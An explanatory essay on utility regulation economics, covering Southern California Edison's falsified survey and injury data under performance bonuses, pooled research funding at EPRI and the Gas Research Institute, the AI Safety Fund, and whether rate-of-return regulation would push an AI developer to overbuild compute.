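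Among companies under caps, an X one percentage point higher was associated with an investment rate about 0.7 points lower, roughly a tenth of the average. Other methods gave larger effects. A higher X leaves a company with less revenue to invest and a lower expected return on what it builds. Cambini and Rondi therefore recommend that regulators who raise X also allow a higher return on planned investment. Swift, by contrast, cut Railtrack's charges by 8% in a single year without specifying a return.

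Investment figures can also miss the neglect that matters most for safety. A company may buy new equipment that saves labour while spending less on inspecting and repairing what it already has. *A new perspective*, a study of 129 Norwegian electricity distributors, notes that regulation of this kind has often improved efficiency and service, but that concern is growing about whether companies invest enough in maintaining their networks.

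## Safety and service bonuses at Southern California Edison

A company under a price cap can profit by letting its service get worse, so many regulators add rewards and penalties for measured results, an approach called performance-based ratemaking. Synapse Energy Economics' *PBR in a Restructured Electricity Industry* (1997) traces early versions to 1906 and describes later schemes for individual power plants, such as the reactor bonuses of the 1980s. According to *Acting on Performance-Based* (2013), modern plans for electric utilities often combine a cap on prices or revenue with targets for reliability, customer service and employee safety.

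Southern California Edison, a utility serving about 13 million people, claimed $83 million in bonuses for 1997–2003 based on customer surveys that its staff had manipulated and injury records that left out many injuries. Elsewhere, though, targets for limiting power cuts seem to have kept service from getting worse.

### How a target works

A typical scheme has a target, a dead band around it in which no money changes hands, a payment for each unit beyond the dead band, and a cap on the total payment. Suppose a utility has five million customers and a target of 60 minutes of power cuts per customer per year. The dead band is five minutes on either side of the target, the payment is $1 million a minute, and the cap is $10 million.

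| Outage minutes per customer | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| 40 | $10 million reward (capped) |
| 48 | $7 million reward |
| 58 | None |
| 72 | $7 million penalty |
| 90 | $10 million penalty (capped) |

The dead band keeps customers from paying a bonus for a mild winter, and the cap limits what either side can lose. But both weaken the incentive to reduce outages. Suppose extra repair crews would cost $2 million a year and cut outages by three minutes. If outages would otherwise be 53 minutes, the crews earn the utility another $3 million, so it hires them. If outages would otherwise be 58 minutes, which is within the dead band, or 44, where the bonus has reached its cap, the crews earn it nothing. In each case, the crews would spare customers 250,000 hours of outages, worth $3 million if customers value an hour of power at $12.

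### Edison's two schemes

The California Public Utilities Commission adopted performance-based ratemaking in the mid-1990s because it thought rate-of-return regulation had become too complex to work well. Its *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes how the schemes for customer satisfaction and employee safety worked and what went wrong with them.

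To measure customer satisfaction, an outside survey company phoned people who had recently dealt with Edison and asked them to rate the service from 1 to 5, or "5+" if it had delighted them. The target was for 64% of scores to be 5 or 5+, averaged over four parts of the business. If the result was more than three points above or below the target, Edison gained or lost $2 million for each further point, up to $10 million a year.

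The safety target was 13 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The dead band was 0.3. The count included first aid cases as minor as a cut that needed a plaster.

The commission later updated both targets using Edison's recent results. By 2003 the survey target was 69% and the injury target was 8.6. If a company has made its results look better than they were, it has to keep doing so after this kind of update just to earn the same bonus.

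### How staff manipulated the surveys

The worst manipulation was among Edison's planners, who design new and altered electricity connections. Some left a dissatisfied customer's telephone number blank or scrambled its digits so that the survey company couldn't call. Others entered the number of a colleague, a relative or a customer they knew would give a high score. Planners also "sold" the survey by handing out mugs and golf balls with 5+ slogans. One planner had to answer the phone "Five-plus is a must", and some told customers that anything below a 5 was a failing grade.

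Meter readers could exclude angry customers even more easily, by not pressing a button. The survey company could call a customer only if the meter reader had pressed that button after talking with them.

Edison was short of experienced planners at the time. It had about 250 before a retirement programme in 1996 and 116 the next year, as construction was picking up. Several planners recalled managers telling them to do whatever it took to get good scores. Edison argued that a few employees had acted alone, but the commission found that some managers had encouraged the falsification and that others should have noticed it.

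Edison also argued that the manipulation hadn't affected its bonuses. Only about 1.6% of the customer records it sent led to a completed survey, so a planner would have had to falsify about 62 records to change one response. This argument is weak because planners didn't falsify records at random. Suppose 65 of every 100 customers would give a top score, and staff block calls to 10 of the other 35. The share of top scores then rises from 65% to 72%, no matter how few customers the survey company calls. If all four parts of the business did this, Edison would go from no bonus to the full $10 million.

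Edison's better evidence that the fraud had little effect was that scores didn't fall noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after the manipulation had stopped. The commission gave more weight to their 20–30% rise between 1997 and 2000, when half the experienced planners had just left. Neither comparison shows how much the fraud raised the scores, since Edison had far more planners by 2004, but the fraud left the commission with no reliable figures to base a bonus on.

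### Injuries that went unreported

Between 1997 and 2002, the number of first aid cases Edison reported fell from 511 to 72 a year. More serious injuries, which safety law required it to record, fell from 702 to 299. These figures should have looked suspicious, because minor injuries are normally much more common than serious ones. The commission's staff cited a rule of thumb of about ten first aid cases for each more serious injury, which would imply roughly 3,000 first aid cases in 2002. The rule is crude, but a single power station, Mohave, had 185 first aid cases that year that were missing from the company's count.

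Edison had never set up a system to collect all first aid cases, even though its bonus depended on them. An internal audit also found that Edison had omitted more than 100 serious injuries from its 1998 log, so it reported an 8% decrease instead of an increase of at least 4%.

Some of this was deliberate. Employees treated their own injuries, saw their own doctors, or used sick leave and vacation instead of reporting lost time. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine* reports that safety managers at the San Onofre nuclear plant pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches. State rules count a wound closed with stitches as a recordable injury but one closed with strips as first aid.

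Edison said that most of the planners who altered data had never heard of the regulator's scheme, so they weren't trying to earn money for shareholders. They did know about the company's own bonuses, which used many of the same measures. The maximum bonus for a unionised worker rose from $400 when the plan began in 1995 to about $3,600 by 1999. Some safety bonuses went to whole teams, and some grew with each month that passed without an injury, so reporting a sprain could cost an employee's colleagues money.

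The commission had set the target using records from 1987–93, which also missed first aid cases, so nobody can say what bonus or penalty accurate records would have produced.

### How the problem came to light

In March 2003 an Edison executive received an anonymous letter about the surveys. The company's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November accused managers of directing the manipulation, and Edison hired outside lawyers. The company notified the commission in March 2004, interviewed hundreds of employees and widened the inquiry to its injury records. Its auditors had examined those records several times since 1998, but hadn't known that first aid cases affected a bonus.

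The commission's staff then conducted their own investigation and found signs of wider misconduct than Edison had disclosed, the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Scale of Faked Data Seen at Edison* reported. In 2007 a judge proposed $160 million in refunds and forfeited bonuses and a $40 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*. The commissioners reduced these sums in September 2008.

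| | Refunded to customers | Claimed but forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction bonuses | $28 million | $20 million |
| Employee safety bonuses | $20 million | $15 million |
| Customers' money for staff bonuses | $32.7 million | None |
| Total | $80.7 million | $35 million |

The California Public Utilities Commission also fined Edison $30 million, which brought the total to $146 million (*CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data*, 2008).

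Edison had no right to most of that total, so only the fine left it worse off than honest reporting would have. Suppose a company can claim $83 million in undeserved bonuses and would have to give them up and pay a $30 million fine if caught. Ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, it gains on average unless its chance of being caught is above about 73%. The commission could have fined Edison up to $102 million but chose a smaller fine because the company had cooperated so fully. The smaller fine was reasonable, since a harsher one might have discouraged other companies from coming forward, but it was a weak deterrent.

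In the settlement that resolved the remaining issues, Edison credited customers with another $4 million and agreed not to propose new shareholder bonuses for customer satisfaction or employee safety until after its 2015 rate case cycle (California Public Utilities Commission, *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement*, 2009). The anonymous letter writer got no reward, though the commission said it might consider making payments to whistleblowers a condition of future schemes.

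### Why strong rewards can backfire

Economists had explained this kind of failure several years before Edison's scheme began. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In a simple version, the worker spends effort t₁ on a task the employer can measure, with some error, and t₂ on one it can't. The employer pays

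pay = fixed wage + α × measured result

where α is the strength of the bonus. The worker finds both kinds of effort equally tiring and therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the total effort. An extra hour on either task costs the worker the same, but only the first task raises pay. Any bonus above zero therefore draws all the effort to the measured task. With no bonus, a worker who doesn't mind a certain amount of work will divide it as the employer asks.

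The employer should choose the α that makes the following as large as possible:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

B is the value of the work, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend partly on luck. If the work is worth little without the second task, the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

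Real workers rarely abandon a task, but even a partial shift of effort can do harm. Suppose a team works eight hours a day without a bonus, four on repairs and four on inspections, and the value of its work is the product of the two, or 16. A bonus for repairs persuades it to work ten hours, nine on repairs and one on inspections. The value falls to 9, although the team is working longer and the repair work that the bonus measures has more than doubled.

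Misreporting can be added to the same model as a third task that raises the measured result but adds nothing to B. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulated accounts and a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating. At Edison, a planner might need days to satisfy a difficult customer but only seconds to change a telephone number. The shortage of experienced staff made good service even harder to provide, so the bonus mostly strengthened the incentive to cheat.

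Instead of weakening bonuses, an employer in the model can give the measured tasks to one person and the unmeasured tasks to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks can't draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. By the same logic, Edison could have given control of customers' contact details and injury records to people whose pay didn't depend on them.

Even when injuries are reported honestly, counting them is a poor way to measure the risk of a disaster. Disasters, like severe reactor accidents, are too rare for anyone to detect a higher risk from a few years of records. When one happens, it barely changes the total. If a company records 400 injuries a year and the scheme counts them all equally, an accident that kills ten workers raises that year's count by 2.5%. For comparison, Edison's dead band in 2002 was about 3% of the target. A count of employees' injuries would also leave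 out the deaths in an accident like the San Bruno explosion, which killed members of the public.

### Targets for power cuts

Outage targets have a better record. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied American electricity distributors from 1993 to 1999, as some states replaced rate-of-return regulation with price caps and similar incentive plans. Competition Economists Group summarises their results in *Empirical studies on the impacts of economic regulation* (2012), a review commissioned by a New Zealand utility. Companies under incentive plans spent less on operations and maintenance, and their average outage lasted nearly 115 minutes longer. Outages didn't get longer under plans with explicit service-quality standards.

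The number of outages didn't change significantly. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka suggest that this is because most outages start with equipment failures, which a utility only partly controls, while the time needed to restore power depends on having crews and spare parts ready. Six years may also be too short for skipped maintenance to cause many more failures, as it was on Britain's railways. The states that adopted standards may also have had more attentive regulators in other ways, so the standards may not have produced all of the benefit.

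Telephone companies showed a similar pattern. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, found that American companies under incentive regulation installed new lines faster and had fewer reported faults, but missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix faults. Companies can therefore improve their average service quality while neglecting part of their service, and a regulator that watches only a few measures may not notice.

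Edison also had outage targets, which caused much less trouble than its other two schemes. An anonymous letter in 2004 alleged that employees were manipulating some of the reliability figures. Edison maintained that the figures were sound, and the 2009 settlement let it keep $8 million in reliability bonuses. The settlement came before anyone had tested the figures at a hearing, so it is only weak evidence that they were accurate.

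### Britain's RIIO and Hawaii's scheme

Performance targets leave capital bias in place because a utility can meet most of them by building something. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tackled both problems together in 2013 with a system called RIIO ("revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs"). Ofgem sets targets for results such as reliability and gives each network company one allowance for its total spending. It adds a fixed share of that spending to the rate base, whether the company spent it on equipment or staff.

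Suppose a network company can relieve an overloaded line by building a new one for £100 million or by paying customers £80 million to use less power at busy times. With a return gap of one percentage point and a 20-year life, ordinary rate-of-return regulation gives shareholders about £6.7 million if the company builds the line and nothing if it doesn't. Now suppose Ofgem allows £100 million, adds 70% of whatever the company spends to the rate base and lets it keep half of any saving. Shareholders then gain £4.7 million from the new line or £13.8 million from the payments to customers, of which £10 million is their share of the saving and £3.8 million comes from the rate base.

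This removes the reason to prefer capital, but it makes the size of the allowance more important. If the company persuades Ofgem to allow £120 million for the same job, shareholders gain another £10 million without any improvement in efficiency. Network companies earned more than Ofgem intended in the first round of RIIO, partly because some allowances and targets were too easy to beat.

Hawaii has gone further than most American states. Since 2021 its main utility, Hawaiian Electric, has had a revenue cap that rises with inflation, less a small dividend for customers. The company can earn rewards for adding renewable energy faster than the law requires and for connecting rooftop solar panels quickly, and it pays penalties for long or frequent outages.

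None of those payments depended on preventing wildfires. In August 2023 a fire started by the company's power lines destroyed the town of Lahaina and killed 102 people. Hawaiian Electric later agreed to pay about half of a $4 billion settlement. The scheme was only two years old and the danger was much older, so there is little reason to blame the fire on the new incentives. But a utility could have done well on every target in the scheme while its lines became more dangerous.

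### What makes a target work

*Performance incentives* (Trémolet and Binder, 2010) quotes a common rule from earlier work that a standard should cover something customers care about, the company can control and the regulator can measure objectively. The length of outages meets all three conditions reasonably well. Customers know when their power is off, and equipment can log the times automatically. Edison's surveys were not an objective measure because its employees influenced who answered them, and its injury count was not objective because it relied on people who lost money by reporting injuries.

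Independent audits would have helped, especially if the auditors had compared sources that staff couldn't easily alter to match. They would have found the missing injuries years earlier by checking medical bills or Mohave's own logs. The penalty for hiding an injury also has to be much larger than the bonus lost by reporting it. If a reported injury costs a team $500 and an audit finds one hidden injury in ten, the team gains by hiding injuries unless the penalty for each one found is more than $5,000.

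For rare disasters, a regulator needs leading indicators, which show danger before an accident, such as overdue inspections or cracked rails still in use. Near misses also warn of danger, but a bonus for having fewer of them would encourage staff to hide them, as Edison's bonus encouraged staff to hide injuries. It is safer to leave near-miss reports out of the bonus and pay for work that an inspector can check afterwards, such as replacing a corroded pipe. Penalties for serious failures should also depend on what inspectors and accident investigators find, so that a company can't avoid them by reporting good results.

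## Pooled research paid for by electricity and gas customers

A regulator can pay a gas company to replace a corroded pipe, but no company has much reason to study why pipes corrode if every other company can use the results. In the 1970s American electricity and gas companies responded by setting up two research institutes and charging the cost to their customers. By the early 1990s the institutes together received about $600 million a year, but their funding shrank quickly once the companies had to compete.

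### Why companies underfund shared research

Suppose ten utilities of equal size could each save $3 million by using the results of a $10 million study. A utility that paid for the study alone would lose $7 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $1 million and come out $2 million ahead. But a utility that expected the other nine to go ahead without it would do better by refusing to pay, because it would still save the full $3 million. If seven utilities refused, the other three would each have to pay about $3.3 million, which is more than they would save, so nobody would do the study. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

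Cost recovery reduces the problem. If a state commission lets a utility recover its $1 million share through prices, the utility's shareholders save nothing by refusing to join. They don't gain much by joining either, since the next rate case will pass most of the $3 million gain on to customers. A regulated utility may therefore need an outside push to join.

When utilities compete, they again have an incentive to refuse to contribute, because a company that contributes can't easily raise its prices to cover the cost if its rivals don't contribute. A charge on every customer in the industry removes this incentive, because no company can gain an advantage by opting out.

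### The Electric Power Research Institute

Electric utilities traditionally left research to the companies that made their equipment. In the 1960s they began to pool money for research, but only $7–10 million a year. In November 1965 a blackout spread across the northeastern United States, and politicians began asking why the industry did so little research. In the early 1970s two senators, Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings, proposed a federal research agency paid for by a tax on each kilowatt-hour.

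EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) describes how the industry avoided the tax. The industry had concluded from its own study that electricity needed $30 billion of research over three decades, part of which the government might pay for. Shearon Harris, who led the utilities' trade association, took the early findings to NARUC, the association of state regulators. In 1971 NARUC passed a resolution that backed a joint programme and prepared the way for utilities to recover its cost through their rates. In March 1972 Harris and another utility executive persuaded the senators to wait a year, and Harris promised to support their bill if the industry failed.

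The utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that year. It opened in January 1973 with one employee, and five years later it had a staff of nearly 420, a budget of about $220 million and more than 900 projects. By the end of 1981 it had 650 sponsors and expected to spend $270 million the next year (EPRI 1981). The sponsors owned about 70% of the country's generating capacity, but the owners of the other 30% could still benefit from much of the work.

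The threat of a tax probably mattered a lot. Harris recalled that few utility executives saw the value of a long-term joint programme, and that most wanted to know how soon their money would produce something customers could appreciate. Regulators' support made the dues affordable, but the senators' deadline gave the executives a reason to agree quickly.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center at EPRI to work out what had gone wrong and what other plants could learn from it. Later that year they founded the separate Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and rates how well their owners run them. Its inspectors could check whether a plant had acted on what EPRI's researchers had explained, such as how a valve might fail. Reactor owners had an unusually strong reason to share what they knew about safety, since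 one company's accident had led to expensive retrofits at every plant.

### The surcharge on natural gas

Gas companies had a more reliable source of money. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, wanted more research during the gas shortages of the 1970s, and the industry responded by forming the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976. From 1978 to 1992, GRI's member pipelines added the same small charge to every unit of gas they carried and passed the money to GRI, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997).

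The charge rose from 0.12 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1978 to about 1.5 cents ten years later. At that rate, a household using 80,000 cubic feet a year paid about $1.20. A fertiliser plant using 10 billion cubic feet paid about $150,000, so its owners had much more reason to ask what they were getting in return.

Large industrial users took that question to court. By the late 1980s gas was plentiful, and GRI was spending more than half of its research money on new or better ways to use it. The users argued that they were paying for research that would increase demand for gas and so raise its price. In *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Silberman (1989) agreed that this was a serious problem. He compared charging existing customers for research that might harm them to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army". The court told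 FERC to approve research only if its success would, on balance, benefit the groups of customers already paying.

FERC then accepted an estimate that the extra demand would raise the price of gas by 15 cents per million British thermal units (Btu), roughly the energy in a thousand cubic feet of gas. Fuller pipelines would lower the cost of transport by 8.3 cents, leaving customers 6.7 cents worse off, not counting any savings from better equipment. FERC nevertheless approved all the research, and the industrial users sued again.

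In the second case, *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Wald (1991) upheld research on more efficient versions of equipment that customers already had, and most research on equipment they might add, such as gas-powered air conditioning. But she rejected an industrial refrigeration project that GRI itself estimated would cost customers more than it saved them. Research on gas-powered vehicles was even harder to justify, because GRI didn't expect it to save existing customers a meaningful amount.

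FERC had defended the refrigeration project partly because it would reduce pollution. Wald replied that only benefits to customers *as* gas customers counted, and cleaner air would benefit everyone. Applied strictly, this test would undervalue safety research, because it leaves out the benefit of protecting people who have never bought gas but can be killed by a pipeline explosion.

### How competition ended the surcharge

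The court cases limited what GRI could study, but competition between pipelines did more damage to its funding. Each pipeline owed GRI a fixed share of its budget, whether or not the pipeline had collected the money from customers. This cost pipelines nothing as long as customers paid the full regulated price. In the late 1980s many customers began demanding discounts, and the pipelines had to make up the difference. *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (Crow 1992) reported that GRI had a budget of $200 million in 1992 and that pipelines were complaining that their stockholders were paying for research meant to benefit consumers, and two pipelines left GRI.

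To keep the others, FERC approved a settlement in 1993 that let a pipeline take any discount out of the surcharge first and pass on only what it collected. Suppose the regulated price for carrying a thousand cubic feet is 40 cents plus a 1.5-cent surcharge, and the pipeline's obligation also works out at 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet. The table shows what happens to the customer's payment under each rule.

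| Customer pays | Old rule: pipeline keeps | Old rule: GRI gets | New rule: pipeline keeps | New rule: GRI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5 cents (no discount) | 40 cents | 1.5 cents | 40 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 41 cents | 39.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 40 cents | 1 cent |
| 38 cents | 36.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 38 cents | Nothing |

The new rule protected pipelines, but it left captive customers to pay more of the cost, since they had no other supplier and so couldn't get a discount. It also made GRI's income less certain as competition increased.

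In 1997 FERC proposed to solve both problems with a compulsory charge on all gas in interstate pipelines, with no discounts and no exemption for non-member pipelines. The charge would pay only for research that benefited consumers in general, such as work on safety and the environment. GRI had identified about $90 million of such projects. William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board, told FERC it was unrealistic to expect anyone to pay voluntarily for benefits spread so widely.

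Too many companies opposed the plan, and in 1998 the industry agreed to phase the surcharge out instead. The budgets fell from $164 million in 1998 to $98 million in 2000 and $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004 (Oil & Gas Journal, *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement*, 1998).

GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, tried to bring the charge back in 2004. It asked for $48 million a year, which would have cost the average household about 67 cents. Gas utilities and the U.S. Department of Transportation supported the request, while gas producers and industrial users opposed it, according to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004).

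FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected the request mainly because the surcharge was supposed to end under the 1998 agreement. FERC also doubted that joint research needed a compulsory charge, though it had argued the opposite seven years earlier. It noted that the institute had already obtained about $42 million a year for research, which was only about a fifth of GRI's 1992 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

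The large users probably opposed the charge because they thought the research wasn't worth what it cost them. They may have been right, even if households gained, since a charge on each unit of gas costs the heaviest users the most. Free riding doesn't easily explain their opposition, because all their competitors would also have paid.

### Electricity research after restructuring

EPRI never had a national surcharge, so its income depended on utilities choosing to pay dues. They became less willing to pay in the mid-1990s, when states began planning to let companies compete to sell electricity. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, contacted 80 utilities to find out what was happening to their research.

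*Electric Utility Restructuring* (Rezendes 1998) summarised the results of that study, GAO's *Federal Research* (1996). Utilities' research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million in 1995 dollars, which implies it had been about $710 million. EPRI's dues fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Only 12 of the 80 utilities left EPRI in those years, but many others paid less. Research managers at 38 of the companies expected further cuts, and managers at only two expected an increase.

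Governments didn't fill the gap. Federal spending on electricity research fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, mainly because Congress was trying to reduce the budget. Eleven large state programmes had also shrunk by 30% since 1993, partly because utilities contributed less to them.

Utilities made these cuts before most of them faced any competition for their retail customers. In *Powering Progress*, a study of American utilities from 1990 to 2000, Sanyal and Cohen (2009) also found that companies cut research significantly as soon as restructuring began, or even when they merely expected it. Some of the spending returned once the new rules became clear, which suggests that uncertainty caused part of the fall. More recently, the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, have described utilities as wary of paying for research where the industry's structure is changing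 quickly, because they may not recover the cost.

The lower spending may not have hurt customers. Power plants in restructuring states also cut their staff and other costs without producing less electricity, and research that customers pay for can be as wasteful as any other expense. Rezendes considered the economic effects unclear because the benefits of research are hard to measure.

The kind of research that utilities cut is more worrying, because they moved money from joint and long-term projects to private ones that would pay off quickly. This is what we would expect from free-riding. Utilities that were only eliminating waste would have had no particular reason to favour one type of project over another. Some research managers suggested a national charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid, so that companies that didn't pay for research couldn't undercut those that did.

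### Who chooses the research and who benefits

An institute that depends on its members' money will tend to study what its members want. GRI's members disagreed about what it should study. Some pipeline companies resented how much it spent on gas production, while in 2004 a producers' association complained that GRI's successor had neglected the subject. The 1998 settlement gave a third of the board's seats to representatives of gas consumers and the public interest. This may have helped, but industrial users still opposed the surcharge six years later.

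Customers may also pay for work that a supplier would otherwise have to fund. EPRI's founders tried to prevent this by concentrating on long-term, risky projects and leaving ordinary product development to manufacturers. GRI went further into product development. The industrial users wanted appliance makers to share the cost of research that would help sell their products, but FERC refused to require it. In 1997 the appliance makers warned that some of them might have to stop producing gas appliances if GRI lost its funding. The warning was an argument for continuing the research, but it also suggests that gas customers had been paying part of the appliance makers' development costs.

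The research may still have been good value. *How the Gas Research Institute Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* credits the institute with 132 commercial products, processes and techniques and with benefits worth at least seven times their cost. Such a ratio depends on how many of these products companies would have developed anyway and on whose savings are counted. Wald noticed that GRI's estimates for the research she reviewed counted savings by people who switched to gas from other fuels, although existing customers had paid for the research.

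A research institute is more likely to keep its results secret when funding is voluntary. It can attract members by withholding results from companies that don't pay, but then fewer companies use them. A compulsory charge removes that reason for secrecy, since everyone has already paid. Withholding results is especially harmful in safety research, because a company that doesn't know about a danger may cause an accident that harms people outside the industry.

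### A voluntary fund for AI safety research

AI developers have a much smaller joint fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, created the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. It gives grants to independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and ways to test them. The fund is worth more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Utilities paid EPRI about 40 times that amount in 1994 alone, but EPRI studied every aspect of electricity, and AI developers also pay for safety research of their own.

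Contributions are voluntary, and a developer that gives nothing can still use whatever the funded researchers publish. No regulator sets a charge or reviews the budget as FERC did for GRI. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, originally ran the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the developers' industry body now manages grants for research into the risks of their products. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum announced the latest recipients in December 2025.

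## Whether a rate-regulated AI developer would overbuild compute

No regulator sets AI developers' prices. Several legal scholars want to regulate parts of the AI industry as a utility, but their most detailed proposals would require open access and fair pricing, not a capped return. If a government capped a developer's return at a rate above the developer's cost of capital, the developer would have good reason to own its chips instead of renting them. It probably wouldn't use much more compute in total unless somebody else had to pay for the chips it turned out not to need.

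### Proposals to regulate AI as a utility

An application such as a chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large model that can serve many applications. Many developers rent the compute for their models from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest separating cloud companies from the layers above them, so that a cloud company couldn't favour its own models. They would also consider making chip companies, cloud providers, data suppliers and model developers serve all customers on equal terms. They note that regulators in other industries have set prices that allow a reasonable return on capital, but they don't recommend this for AI.

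*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a similar separation, along with rules on equal treatment, switching between providers and national security. The rules exempt computing that a company owns and uses itself, so they wouldn't cover the data centres Meta builds for its own AI. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting cloud companies under the state commissions that already regulate electricity.

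Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes a proposal to stop AI developers from discriminating between companies that build products on their models. Its main example is Windsurf, a coding company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) comes closest to proposing rate-of-return regulation. It lists such regulation among the traditional tools for markets like these and asks Congress to consider which tools suit each layer. But the rules it suggests as a starting point are again mostly about access.

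| Proposal | Layers | Main rules | Capped return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Chips, cloud, data and models | Separate cloud from higher layers; equal access | Described but not recommended |
| *How to Regulate the Cloud* | Cloud | Separation, equal treatment, easier switching, security | No |
| Nie and colleagues | Cloud | Public prices, equal treatment, compatible systems | No |
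| AI neutrality, as Vanderbilt Law School describes it | Models | Equal treatment of companies that use a model | No |
| *After the AI Crash* | Chips, cloud and models | Separation, equal treatment, compatible systems | Listed as an option |

Others make the case more broadly. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that foundation models resemble electric infrastructure. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) calls for both utility-style regulation of private companies and publicly owned AI.

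Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, points out that utility law has never followed a single model. Lawmakers have used it to prevent high prices and favouritism, but also to speed up the building of infrastructure, so extra investment may be part of its purpose. Knowledge Problem says that American utilities' bias towards capital spending helped bring electricity to everyone in the 20th century. A government that wanted more domestic compute might accept some overbuilding for a similar reason.

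### Objections to setting prices for AI

Narechania and Sitaraman disagree with commentators who think AI changes too quickly to regulate. They argue that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even though the technology is improving fast. This is a good defence of access rules, which mainly require a regulator to know which companies control each layer. To set a rate of return, a regulator also has to forecast costs and demand, decide how long a chip will stay useful and judge whether each purchase was prudent. Knowledge Problem argues that rate-of-return regulation works tolerably well when demand grows slowly and predictably, but demand for compute has not grown that way.

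Another objection is that AI is already competitive, partly because anyone can download and adapt openly released models. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that these models will do much to weaken the largest companies, which can use free software to draw outside developers towards their own products. According to *After the AI Crash*, three developers collect 88% of foundation model revenue, and three companies collect 63% of cloud computing revenue. But three companies can still compete hard on price, so a market can be concentrated enough to justify access rules without giving any company the captive customers that a utility has.

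Cohen argues in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that utility regulation is mainly designed to give people access to infrastructure, and that it has worked badly for newer problems in energy and water, such as how to configure the infrastructure and where its inputs should come from. Deciding how much compute to build, and whether to spend money on something else, is a problem of this kind.

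### What would enter the rate base

Suppose a government nevertheless applied ordinary rate-of-return regulation to an AI developer. The chips and data centres the developer owned would enter its rate base. Rented compute, electricity and salaries would be operating costs, which the developer would recover from customers without earning a profit on them.

Training runs are harder to classify. A developer may spend billions of dollars training a model and then sell access to it for a year or two. The regulator could treat that spending as an operating cost, or capitalise it by adding it to the rate base and depreciating it while the model is in use. If the developer trained the model on its own chips, the regulator would have to make sure customers didn't pay for the same chips twice. The gas company in the *Hope* case wanted a similar double payment for its old wells.

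Capitalising training could also affect safety work. The salaries of people who help train a model might enter the rate base, while those of people who test it after release would not. The developer would then have a reason to classify as much work as possible as training.

Suppose the allowed return is 12% and the cost of capital is 10%. The developer buys $50 billion of chips and depreciates them evenly over five years, so their average value is about $25 billion. Shareholders gain the two-percentage-point difference on that value, which is about $0.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion over the life of the chips. If the developer rents the same capacity instead, shareholders gain nothing.

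This could lead the developer to buy chips when renting is cheaper. Owning them costs an average of $12.5 billion a year ($10 billion of depreciation and $2.5 billion of financing). Suppose a cloud company offers the same computing for $12 billion because it can keep its chips busier. If the developer buys anyway, customers pay $13 billion a year instead of $12 billion. Half of the extra $1 billion is the developer's gain, and the other half is wasted on the higher cost of owning.

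The bias would be stronger for assets that last longer. The table shows what the developer would gain from spending $10 billion a year on each item, once the first assets it bought were fully depreciated.

| Item | Depreciation period | Average rate base | Yearly gain from a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and power equipment | 20 years | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Chips | 5 years | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
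| Capitalised training runs | 2 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Rented compute | None | None | None |
| Salaries | None | None | None |

A regulated developer might therefore be more likely to put up buildings too early, or make them too large, than to fill them with too many chips.

Much of the effect might also be a change in who owns compute. A developer that rented all its compute and treated its training as an operating cost would have almost no rate base and therefore almost no allowed profit. It could increase both by buying data centres from its cloud provider. This would add billions of dollars to its rate base without adding any chips to the world's supply, much as utilities can enlarge their rate bases by taking over assets from a sister company.

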